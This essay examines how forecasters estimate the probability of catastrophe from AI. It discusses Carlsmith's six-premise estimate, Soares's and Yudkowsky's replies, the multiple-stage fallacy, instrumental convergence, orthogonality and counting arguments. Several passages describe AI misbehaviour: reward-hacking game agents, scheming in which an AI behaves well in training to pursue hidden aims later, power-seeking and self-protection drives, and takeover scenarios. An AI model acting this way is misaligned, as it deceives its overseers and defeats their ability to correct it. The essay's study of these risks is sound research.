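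Kruel's example is the prediction that Mary will buy one of the thousands of products in a supermarket. It sounds safe if one lists reasons she might go, such as hunger, thirst or needing a new coffee machine, but less safe if one lists what the trip requires, which is that she has money, she needs something and the shop is open. He added that he didn't even know whether Mary was a person or a dog. He thought the institute's many routes to disaster were like Mary's reasons for shopping. They all depended on someone building artificial general intelligence and on it improving itself explosively, so no number of routes could make the disaster more probable than those two things both happening.

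One commenter called the choice a false dichotomy, because logic allows anyone to write any such claim in either form. Mary's trip is a mixture of both:

(hungry OR thirsty OR needs a coffee machine) AND has money AND shop is open

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about disasters, which might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. Although rewriting a claim doesn't change its probability, it changes which other probabilities a person has to estimate, and people estimate some better than others.

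Kruel also thought that defining "explosive self-improvement" exactly would reveal many more conditions, each lowering the probability. That is only partly right, because a condition doesn't lower the probability if the earlier ones already guarantee it. And a definition that requires, say, a tenfold improvement within a week leaves a tenfold improvement within a month out of the calculation, though it might be just as dangerous. Another commenter complained that Kruel had shown only that the risk *could* depend on several conditions all being met, without saying what they were.

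His point about shared assumptions still holds despite these objections. Routes that depend on the same assumption tend to fail together, as do arguments that share a premise, so each route after the first has to be judged as if the earlier ones had failed. Suppose three routes to an outcome depend on an assumption that has a 60% chance of being true. Each route has a five in six chance of working if the assumption is true, and none works if it is false.

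| Route | Chance of working, judged alone | Chance of working if the earlier routes have failed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 17% |
| Third | 50% | 3% |

Treating the three routes as independent gives an 88% chance that at least one works, but the correct figure is 60%. If the first route fails, that is evidence that their shared assumption is false, so the other two are much less likely to work than they seemed. Someone who presents several routes to an intelligence explosion should therefore be able to say how likely each would be if the others had failed.

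### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asks whether AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand what they would gain by having power over people. He breaks the case for catastrophe into premises that must all be true, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

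| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
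| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The argument does not depend on a sudden intelligence explosion or a single AI that takes over the world, and Carlsmith says he emphasises both less than earlier writers did. His inferences are still verbal. He gives the second premise 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks, but goes no higher because collections of specialised systems might do those tasks without either. He gives the fourth only 65%, partly because he expects smaller accidents to warn people in time. For the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less than the loss of all human power.

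Carlsmith is quite suspicious of the total. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low or high estimates for every premise, and his own central figure varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He lists three ways that multiplying the probabilities could mislead: people may fail to imagine how much they would learn if the earlier premises came true, they may dislike giving any premise a very high probability, and the catastrophe may happen even if a premise is false. The third makes 5% a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for it. He also has more general doubts, because visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong and because most of the people he discusses AI with already worry about it. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

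To see whether the number of premises caused the result, he cut them to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%. This is a weak test, because he had already seen the longer version's answer and says he tried to keep his numbers consistent.

Open Philanthropy published reviews of the report, and the reviewers' overall estimates differed widely. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put it above 77%. The superforecasters also answered a simpler pair of questions. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it came, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. The later deadline or the smaller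 number of steps may explain why this is higher than 1%.

### Survival as the long chain

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, disagrees with Carlsmith about AI, but he also objects to the form of the estimate. A reader who tries to be reasonably uncertain will give every step a probability near 50%. Six steps then produce a figure near 1 in 64, or 1.5%, and three produce 1 in 8, or 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares feared that the number of steps had produced it. But the version with three premises did not come out near 12.5%, as it should have if the number of steps were the whole explanation.

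Soares happened to run a similar test on himself. On the short version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then guessed that six premises would bring him lower, and they did, to 69%. (These were off-the-cuff figures, and one person's, but the effect was in the direction he predicted.)

Soares instead broke survival into several conditions that must all hold. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, and so conclude that the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares used these numbers, which he did not endorse, to show that moderate estimates can make survival look unlikely, just as they make catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's version. Carlsmith replied that the argument assumes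 survival requires all three conditions, which nobody should hold with certainty. For instance, a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem.

Soares, posting as So8res (2022), expanded the idea the next year in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He put the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive above 90%, and grouped what has to go right to avoid it under three headings. The world must allow someone to use AI to make things safe, which requires, among other things, that a leading organisation has enough time and that governments don't get in the way. Researchers must solve the technical problem, noticing every lethal difficulty in time to deal with it. The leading organisation must care about the problem, tell real solutions from false ones under pressure, and keep its technology from leaking. Ruin is disjunctive if failure at any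 one of these is enough to cause it.

He anticipated the objection that he was treating survival the way he had accused Carlsmith of treating catastrophe. He agreed that his conditions were correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is, and that his list could not push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about that competence. Meeting one condition could also make up for failing another, and people might avoid the problem, perhaps by developing brain emulation first. So he didn't multiply probabilities to get his 90%, which is based largely on his low opinion of human institutions. He cites the American government's handling of COVID-19 as evidence for that opinion, and a reader who thinks better of institutions has little reason to accept the figure, however many conditions he lists.

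A commenter called titotal noticed that the list also omitted a premise on which every route to ruin depends, that an early AI that turned against people would defeat them. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, answered that human intelligence is easy to surpass. One of his examples was AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook some 2,500 years of human skill at Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He granted that this proved nothing about the sciences, where a program cannot generate its own data by playing. The omitted assumption is the kind Kruel had warned about, since all the routes fail if it is false.

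### The multiple-stage fallacy

In a post called *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky named the error that worried Soares. Someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a number that is small more because of the method than because the outcome is unlikely. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped found, lists three main sources of the error: people fail to condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages, avoid very high probabilities, and leave out routes that skip a stage.

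The standard example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the campaign into six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Arbital suggests that when Silver estimated the late stages, he pictured Trump as he was in August rather than as a candidate who had already passed four stages. The sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, never took place because Trump had won enough delegates in the fifth.

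The example is weaker evidence than people sometimes think. Replacing Silver's combined 25% for the last two stages with the markets' 75% triples his original estimate, but only from 1.6% to 4.7%, which is still small. Arbital allows that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August. The example is also a single case, and it became famous because the unlikely outcome happened.

Splitting a forecast into many stages can make the overall estimate too low, because people are reluctant to use high probabilities. If an outcome has a 90% chance and someone divides it into 24 stages, the average stage needs a probability of about 99.6%. Few people would give a claim about future technology a probability that high. Most would consider even 95% bold, but 24 stages at 95% each give an overall probability of 29%.

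The failure to condition is harder to see, since a forecaster can know the rule and still break it. Suppose she gives equal credence to two views of AI. Under the first, each of five stages towards some outcome has a probability of 0.9, and under the second, each has a probability of 0.3. Her average for each stage is 0.6, and multiplying five of those gives 0.08. But the outcome has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, if the first view is right, and 0.3⁵, or 0.002, if the second is. The average of those two probabilities is 0.30, nearly four times the 0.08 she got by multiplying the stage averages.

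The multiplication is valid, but she should not use 0.6 for every stage. Each stage that comes true is evidence for the first view, so her estimate for the next stage should rise.

| Stage | Credence in the first view on reaching this stage | Probability of this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The probabilities in the right-hand column multiply to 0.30. By the fifth stage, she has to assign nearly 0.9 to something she would have given 0.6 at the outset. Soares similarly argues that if the first stages of someone's forecast come true, whatever led that person to predict them was probably at least partly right.

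The effect is smaller but still large with real figures. Carlsmith's total for the six premises is 5%, and Soares's is 69%. A reader who gives each of them half her credence should average the two totals, which gives 37%. If she instead averages their probabilities for each premise and then multiplies the averages, she gets 23%.

A LessWrong user looked for correlations between reviewers' ratings of the six premises in Carlsmith's report. The correlation was positive for thirteen of the fifteen pairs of premises, so reviewers who rated one premise highly tended to rate the other highly too. If each correlation were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, thirteen or more would be positive only about 0.4% of the time. General attitudes could explain the pattern. For example, someone who expects AI to advance in sudden jumps will probably think both that safe systems are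 hard to build and that dangerous ones would win.

The user told readers to put almost no weight on that figure. The correlations are not independent, chance could still be a likely explanation even though it would rarely produce such a result, and the user might not have reported a result that pointed the other way. The user also dropped one anonymous reviewer. Soares had given figures for all six premises, but the user instead took his answers to the three-premise version and split two of them evenly to fill the six. Soares's figures were also far above most of the others, and one reviewer with high figures throughout makes positive correlations more likely. The pattern concerns differences between people, so it matters for one person's forecast only to the extent that she is unsure whom to believe, as most readers are on this subject.

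Correlation between stages can lower a forecast's overall probability as well as raise it. If a company repeatedly fixes faults only after they have caused trouble, its record of successful repairs is a reason to expect the next fault to cause trouble too. If an outcome requires the company to make many such repairs and then prevent a fault, the forecaster should give that last stage a lower probability, given those repairs, than it would have had at the start.

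### Whether it is a fallacy

Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that people should not reason in stages at all because even Silver had got it wrong. The product rule is a theorem, and it applies to any claim that two things will both happen. Carlsmith's example is the prediction that on New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. This requires several unlikely things to happen, and dividing it into stages is the best way to see how unlikely it is. He thinks the skill lies in dividing an argument at its real uncertainties and making anything that connects the stages a separate premise. If Trump's chances depended on whether he was a much better campaigner than people thought, Silver should have asked about that first.

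The name "multiple stage fallacy" causes confusion because it can refer either to the three mistakes or to merely listing stages. In his original post, Yudkowsky called programmer Jeff Kaufman's breakdown of the prospects for cryonics an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), where he accepted that Yudkowsky had described a way of getting a predictive model wrong. Commenters on the exchange later said that none of the errors were obvious in Kaufman's estimate, and that Yudkowsky had insinuated them more than he had shown them.

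In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He multiplied five probabilities: 90% that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, 30% that better methods then fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss, and 80% that it could defeat humanity. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because he had conditioned each stage on the ones before. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

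*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that forecasters can say they have conditioned each stage's probability on the earlier stages without having done so. The blogger had defended his figures by taking "the outside view on each step", meaning that he relied on general uncertainty about claims of that kind. The reply uses the same method to reach a high estimate of risk. Humanity survives the next hundred years only if it survives each of them, and a 99% chance of surviving a year as remote as 2093 sounds modest. Multiplying the 99% chances for all hundred years gives a 37% chance of survival and a 63% chance of disaster. The reply also objects that the five stages omit other routes to disaster, such as a person using an obedient AI to build a weapon, or humans slowly losing influence.

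That complaint is weaker against 2.6% as a figure for misalignment alone, and the blogger estimated misuse separately, at 8%. The objection about conditioning is stronger. If ordinary training fails to produce a safe system, the most likely reason is that the problem is hard, which makes better methods more likely to fail too. If he raised the probability of failure at that stage from 30% to 50%, his total would rise to 4.3%. If he also thought that a world that had failed twice would be slow to shut the system down, and raised the probability of failure at that stage from 40% to 60%, the total would rise to 6.5%. These changes matter, but his estimate would still be much closer to 2.6% than to the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. They disagree mostly about whether safe AI is hard to build, which no rule about stages can settle.

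*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that listing alternative routes to an outcome can inflate an estimate as easily as listing stages can shrink one. If there are twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a true probability of 1%, the chance of at least one happening is 18%. Most people find it hard to tell 1% from 5%, and someone who assigns 5% to each route will get 64%.

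### What people do when they don't multiply

Psychology experiments offer evidence about which error is more natural. Muehlhauser supported his claim that people underestimate disjunctive events by citing Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which describes a study by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. Most preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to a bet on drawing red once from a bag that was half red (50%). They also preferred the single draw from the half-red bag to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (52%). Both times, they preferred the less likely bet. Their estimates had stayed too close to the probability of a single draw, which makes long chains of events look too likely and lists of alternatives look too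 unlikely.

This supports Muehlhauser's point about routes, but it is equally a warning about chains of argument, including the institute's. It is also compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy, because the errors are different. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the probability of each draw but misjudged the combined probability, while a forecaster who calculates the combined probability correctly may still have started with the wrong numbers.

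Adding detail to a story can also make it seem more probable when it should seem less probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most students (85%) chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

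Critics have argued that students take "probable" to mean something like "fitting". Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that wording affects people's answers. When they asked for percentages of men in a health survey, 65% of people gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When they asked how many out of 100 men, only 25% did.

Their study of forecasters is closer to arguments about AI. In 1982 they questioned 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion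 and suspension together. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the scenario more convincing even though an added condition can't make it more probable. A scenario in which an AI copies itself, earns money and then acquires weapons can be convincing for the same reason. Splitting the scenario into stages and multiplying their probabilities guards against this error, because the product can't exceed the probability of any one stage.

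Listing the ways an event could happen can also raise people's estimates of its probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford students to estimate the percentage of deaths in the United States due to various causes. Students who judged natural causes as a single category said 58% on average, while the estimates of those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately added up to 73%. Unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and the rest separately, so the separate estimates totalled 126%. The true shares were 92% natural and 8% unnatural, so itemising made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate. Listing the ways AI could go wrong will likewise raise readers' estimates of disaster, and listing the ways people could prevent it will lower them,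 even if readers already knew of every item.

People also underrate whatever a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several main branches, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Carlsmith and Soares both leave little room for scenarios outside their own lists, and this result suggests it may be too little.

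Splitting a question into parts makes the answer more accurate for some questions but not for others. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied estimates of quantities such as how much of a certain camera film Americans use in a year, which can be worked out from the number of families, the share that own the right camera, and the amount of film each of those families uses. They first reanalysed two earlier studies, in which splitting had helped on nine problems where the quantity was very large and people were very unsure of it, but not on six others. They then ran new experiments with 280 people and 1,078 estimates, and found the same pattern. On the easier problems, people who split the question often did worse.

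Someone could look up these quantities, and the parts were more familiar than the whole. Most people have a better idea of how many families there are than of how much film those families use. Carlsmith's stages offer less of that advantage. He gave 40% to the premise about how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power, one of the two lowest probabilities he multiplied. He wrote that he found this difficulty especially hard to think about.

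## Predicting an outcome without predicting the route

Yudkowsky replied in 2010 that his key predictions were simple and that most of them were "antipredictions". If he was right, calculations of how errors accumulate hardly apply to them.

### Antipredictions

An antiprediction is a claim that sounds startling but supposedly follows from having no reason to expect the narrow, familiar alternative. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (Yudkowsky, 2008) introduced the idea with a news story about a new Australian lottery. A man in the street put his chance of winning at fifty-fifty, because "either I win or I don't". He gave the two outcomes equal weight, although one contains a single combination of balls and the other contains millions. "You won't win" sounds bold only to someone who divides the possibilities that way. Yudkowsky thought people make the same mistake about aliens. The prediction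 that they will have no sense of humour sounds oddly specific, because every mind that people have met has one.

In the 2010 discussion he gave two examples about AI. The first was that most possible artificial minds are unlikely to run at human speed, that slow ones which never speed up will drop out of consideration, and that the fast ones are the worry. The second was that most possible artificial minds are unfriendly, and that most intuitive ways of building a friendly one fail because the intuitions are flawed. He conceded that the argument about self-improving AI came closer to being complicated.

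A commenter replied that these were antipredictions only relative to the robots of science fiction. The commenter argued that most possible artificial minds are neither friendly nor unfriendly, unless "mind" is defined so strictly that nobody now alive will see one. On speed, the commenter cited Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. If thinking takes up 90% of the time in a research project and waiting for experiments takes up the rest, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster will finish the project only about ten times faster.

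The 2008 post also has an antiprediction about how long an intelligence explosion would take. Yudkowsky pointed out that nothing is special about weeks and years on a scale that runs from the Planck time, a unit of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, to the age of the universe. If an AI on ordinary processors improves itself explosively at all, he argued, it will probably do so in under a week or over a century, because the gap between the two is not a wide target. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument, and it is easy to see why. The probability that falls in the gap depends on the range a person considers and on whether she treats every tenfold increase in time as equally likely or every year:

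| Range, and what counts as equally likely | Under a week | A week to a century | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck time to age of universe, each tenfold increase | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| One hour to 10,000 years, each tenfold increase | 28% | 47% | 25% |
| One hour to 10,000 years, each year | 0.0002% | 1% | 99% |

None of the rows uses knowledge of AI, yet the probability of an intelligence explosion in under a week ranges from two in a million to 81%. The lottery doesn't have this problem because the organisers built a machine that makes every combination of balls equally likely. Nobody has described a comparable process that would fix the probabilities for how long an intelligence explosion takes.

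People also know something about minds. Carl Shulman, commenting on the 2008 post, defended the idea that aliens might have a sense of humour. He argued that widely useful traits will be common, and that people probably have a good share of them. Rhyme, for example, would help any creature whose memory links words that sound alike, even though it looks like a human quirk. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky kept treating arguments that a sudden leap was possible as proof that it was inevitable. Robin Hanson, who was debating Yudkowsky at the time, put the chance of a single AI suddenly improving itself and taking over the world at under 1%, though he thought even a 1% chance would be serious.

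### Picking the winner of a chess game

There is a better reason to think that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it, one based on knowledge instead of ignorance. Under the Elo system, which rates chess players by their past results, a player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 0.91 points a game, with a draw counting as half a point. A spectator with an even chance of guessing each of her moves has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing forty in a row, but he can still be fairly confident that she will win. She doesn't need any particular sequence of moves, because if her opponent blocks one attack, she can look for another.

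The spectator can do this because he knows her goal and the game she is playing, and has evidence that she plays it better than her opponent. Making the same kind of prediction about a future AI would depend on how much of this is true of the AI.

Her goal is the hardest part to replace. An AI that is much better than people at getting what it aims for will probably get it, but we can't predict what happens to people without knowing what that aim is. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, explains why even an AI's developers might not know its goal. It describes a system trained to win a boat race in a video game, with points as the reward. The system steered in circles, collecting points, and never finished the race. Another system learned to collect shields that protected it from monsters, and kept collecting them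 where there were no monsters.

The contest is also less clear than chess, in which two players start with equal forces and one can win only if the other loses. People and an AI might want compatible things, and other AI systems, companies and governments would also take part. The starting position matters too. A grandmaster who gives up her queen before the first move can lose to a club player, and people would start with control of the power stations and data centres. In some contests, greater skill hardly helps, since two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses.

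Evidence of superior skill is easier to get, but only in one field at a time. A chess program's rating comes from games against rated opponents. Karnofsky's third step is about a contest for control of the world, in which nobody has a rating, so a forecaster has to judge how far success at programming or persuasion would carry over to that contest.

A forecast of disaster that leaves out the route is also harder to test, because without predicted stages to check along the way, people have little to check until it is too late to matter. In 2010 XiXiDu asked Yudkowsky what evidence could change his prediction that badly made AI would probably wipe people out. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a similar complaint. It says they neither set out their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could refute, and that they rely on an analogy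 with evolution.

### Means that serve almost any goal

Two claims are meant to fill the gap left by the unknown goal. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will tend to improve itself, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, and said that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". To get from there to a danger for people, the argument needs five premises:

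1. The AI chooses its actions for their expected effect on some goal.
2. For most goals, it helps to have more resources, more ability and continued operation.
3. The AI is capable enough to notice this and act on it.
4. Nothing else in its goals or circumstances outweighs the benefit.
5. It seeks these means on a scale that brings it into conflict with people.

The first premise is open to dispute. Bales and colleagues report that the researcher Eric Drexler thinks people can and should build advanced AI without goals in this sense. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build systems that have such goals, and adds that goals may also emerge unintentionally in training.

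The second premise is central to the argument, and it is plausible. Even an AI that only wanted to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. Some goals are exceptions, such as doing nothing. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goals of using as few resources as possible and of being as unintelligent as possible. Each of the means also needs its own argument. The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that an AI would always want to improve itself, because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, which is the same problem people have with AI.

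The fourth premise gets less attention. An agent won't necessarily use a means just because it would be useful. Money helps with nearly every human goal, but few people rob banks, because they might get caught or because they think it wrong. A forecaster therefore also has to argue that the AI would face no effective penalty and have no scruples. The more capable the AI, the less the penalties would matter, so the forecast depends heavily on the AI's goals. The fifth premise is about scale and needs its own support, even if, as some people now say, the behaviour of existing systems confirms instrumental convergence.

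The second claim concerns scruples. The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It rests on the premises that intelligence, in the relevant sense, is skill at finding the best means to an end, and that this skill does not determine which end to pursue. The conclusion follows easily, but it establishes only that a brilliant AI could have a terrible goal, not how likely that is.

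Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in this narrow sense, but argue that an AI would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals and change them. Such an AI would look for rational and ethical coherence and might give up a terrible goal. If they are right, "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through the argument. Bales and colleagues object that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining themselves in this way, so the richer kind of intelligence, at least as humans have it, does not reliably remove dangerous goals.

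### Caplan's four answers

In 2016 Yudkowsky put his case to the economist Bryan Caplan as four statements, and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan answered each in turn:

| Yudkowsky's statement | Caplan's answer |
|---|---|
| Intelligence can serve any compact goal, so AIs are not automatically nice | Agrees that they are not automatically nice, but finds the rest too full of jargon to judge |
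| An AI doesn't have to hate people to hurt them, because most goals give it reasons to seize resources and hide its intentions | Agrees |
| In scenarios "more plausible than not", AIs could gain ability very rapidly, get very far ahead, or both | Disagrees "in spirit" |
| Together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem | Disagrees |

On the third statement, Caplan thought that Hanson had won the debate about sudden leaps. He also objected to the wording because anything is a "possibility", and wanted an unconditional probability with a date. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter, but said that neither he nor anyone else had good knowledge of when such AI would arrive. When pressed for a distribution, he inferred a horizon of 8 to 40 years from his own plans. He was firmer about what would come next, saying he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI could pass for human in any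 one-hour test of human abilities and life was still going on as usual two years later. This prediction could at least be proved wrong, but only two years after such an AI exists.

On the fourth statement, Caplan pointed out that no species is automatically nice, including ours. The conclusion needs the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice. He found this plausible too, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and that worried him no more than the un-nice governments that already exist.

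A reader noticed a tension here. Caplan had agreed that an AI with an indifferent goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, would have reasons to harm people. Nobody would have to build it with bad intentions. He can resist this by denying that such goals are likely, or that such an AI would ever become powerful enough to matter. Yudkowsky asked him which of these he meant. (Another reader gave all four statements even odds and multiplied them to get a 6% chance of trouble, without asking how much more likely the fourth would become if the first three were true.)

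Caplan was right about the logic. Orthogonality implies that a harmful goal is possible, and convergence explains why many goals would be harmful, but the case also needs a reason to think that an actual AI would have one of them.

### Counting possible goals

The usual reason is a counting argument. An AI could have any of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of those are good for people, so its goal will probably be bad for people.

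This needs a probability measure, a rule that assigns a probability to each region of the space. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) explains the difficulty with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the edge, is longer than a side of the triangle. If you choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If you choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If you choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/4. All three methods spread the probability evenly, but over different things, and "at random" doesn't determine which method is right.

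A commenter defended the counting argument by saying that, although people may not know the right measure for AI goals, friendly goals get a tiny share under almost any measure unless someone builds in a lot of specific information to favour them. The post's author replied that this defence was itself a counting argument, applied to measures. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite readily. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that produces "don't kill us" just as readily.

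The defender's own odds started so small that writing them out would take thousands of zeros, rose to perhaps 20% once the AI had learned from ordinary human data, and reached perhaps 50% after further training. The defender made these figures up on the spot to illustrate the point, and said that "almost all the work" lies in figuring out how the details of training change the odds. I think that concedes the main issue. If training can raise the odds from practically zero to 50%, the count used to set the starting odds tells us very little about where training ends.

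### Training does not draw at random

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, press this objection much harder. They criticize a counting argument about scheming, where an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith had written in a report on scheming that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme and so earn high reward, whereas an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do as well. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce one.

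Belrose and Pope reply with a parody, an argument of the same form with a false conclusion. Of the possible neural networks that fit a set of training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce one that fails. Machine-learning researchers once worried that it would, but it doesn't. Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to assign answers to all the pairs has more than 430 million digits, and almost every assignment that gets the 992 right gets most of the others wrong.

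Ordinary training could have produced networks that do badly on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training examples almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones. Such networks often lie close to the ones that ordinary training finds. In an example from Belrose and Pope, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, although networks with less than 53% accuracy lay nearby. Training adjusts a network in many small steps, each of which reduces its errors, and this process evidently makes some networks much more likely than others.

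Several people answered that the parody counts the wrong things. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed counting programs instead. Among programs that are 100 bits long, if 40 bits are enough to specify a function, the other 60 can take any values, so 2⁶⁰ programs compute it. A function that needs 50 bits gets only 2⁵⁰ programs, about a thousandth as many. A random program is therefore more likely to compute a simple function, and since addition is much simpler than a list of arbitrary answers, this count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. A later commenter applied the same idea to goals, arguing that an instruction to pursue whatever goal the next random bits describe is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and that the random bits will rarely describe anything people want.

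This saves the counting argument from the parody, but the argument now depends on a claim about which networks training favours. Belrose and Pope point out that *simple* could mean several things, and it is not clear which meaning matters for a neural network. Another commenter asked what counting adds once some possibilities weigh far more than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, one can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible guess is wrong.

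The same commenter cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The AI learned to go right and ignore the coin. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training rounds, it learned to go for the coin. So training can instil the wrong goal, but here a little more variety fixed it, even though countless strange goals still fitted everything the AI had seen.

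I don't think this success carries over to scheming as easily as Belrose and Pope suggest. Developers can detect a network that fails to generalise by testing it on new examples. A schemer would pass that test because it would understand that it was in training and act accordingly, which the game-playing AI could not do. An AI capable enough to scheme might behave perfectly throughout training with almost any long-term goal, so its good behaviour would be weaker evidence of its goal than correct sums are of a network's ability to add.

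Carlsmith replied that he relied on a looser argument. Suppose that a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all you know is that Bob ate at one of them on Saturday. You should give a substantial probability to a Chinese restaurant. Suppose you then learn that Bob spent another day playing golf, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. This shows that counting options can mislead, but not that Bob avoids Chinese food. Carlsmith agreed that real evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh the count, but he didn't think that learning to add was such evidence.

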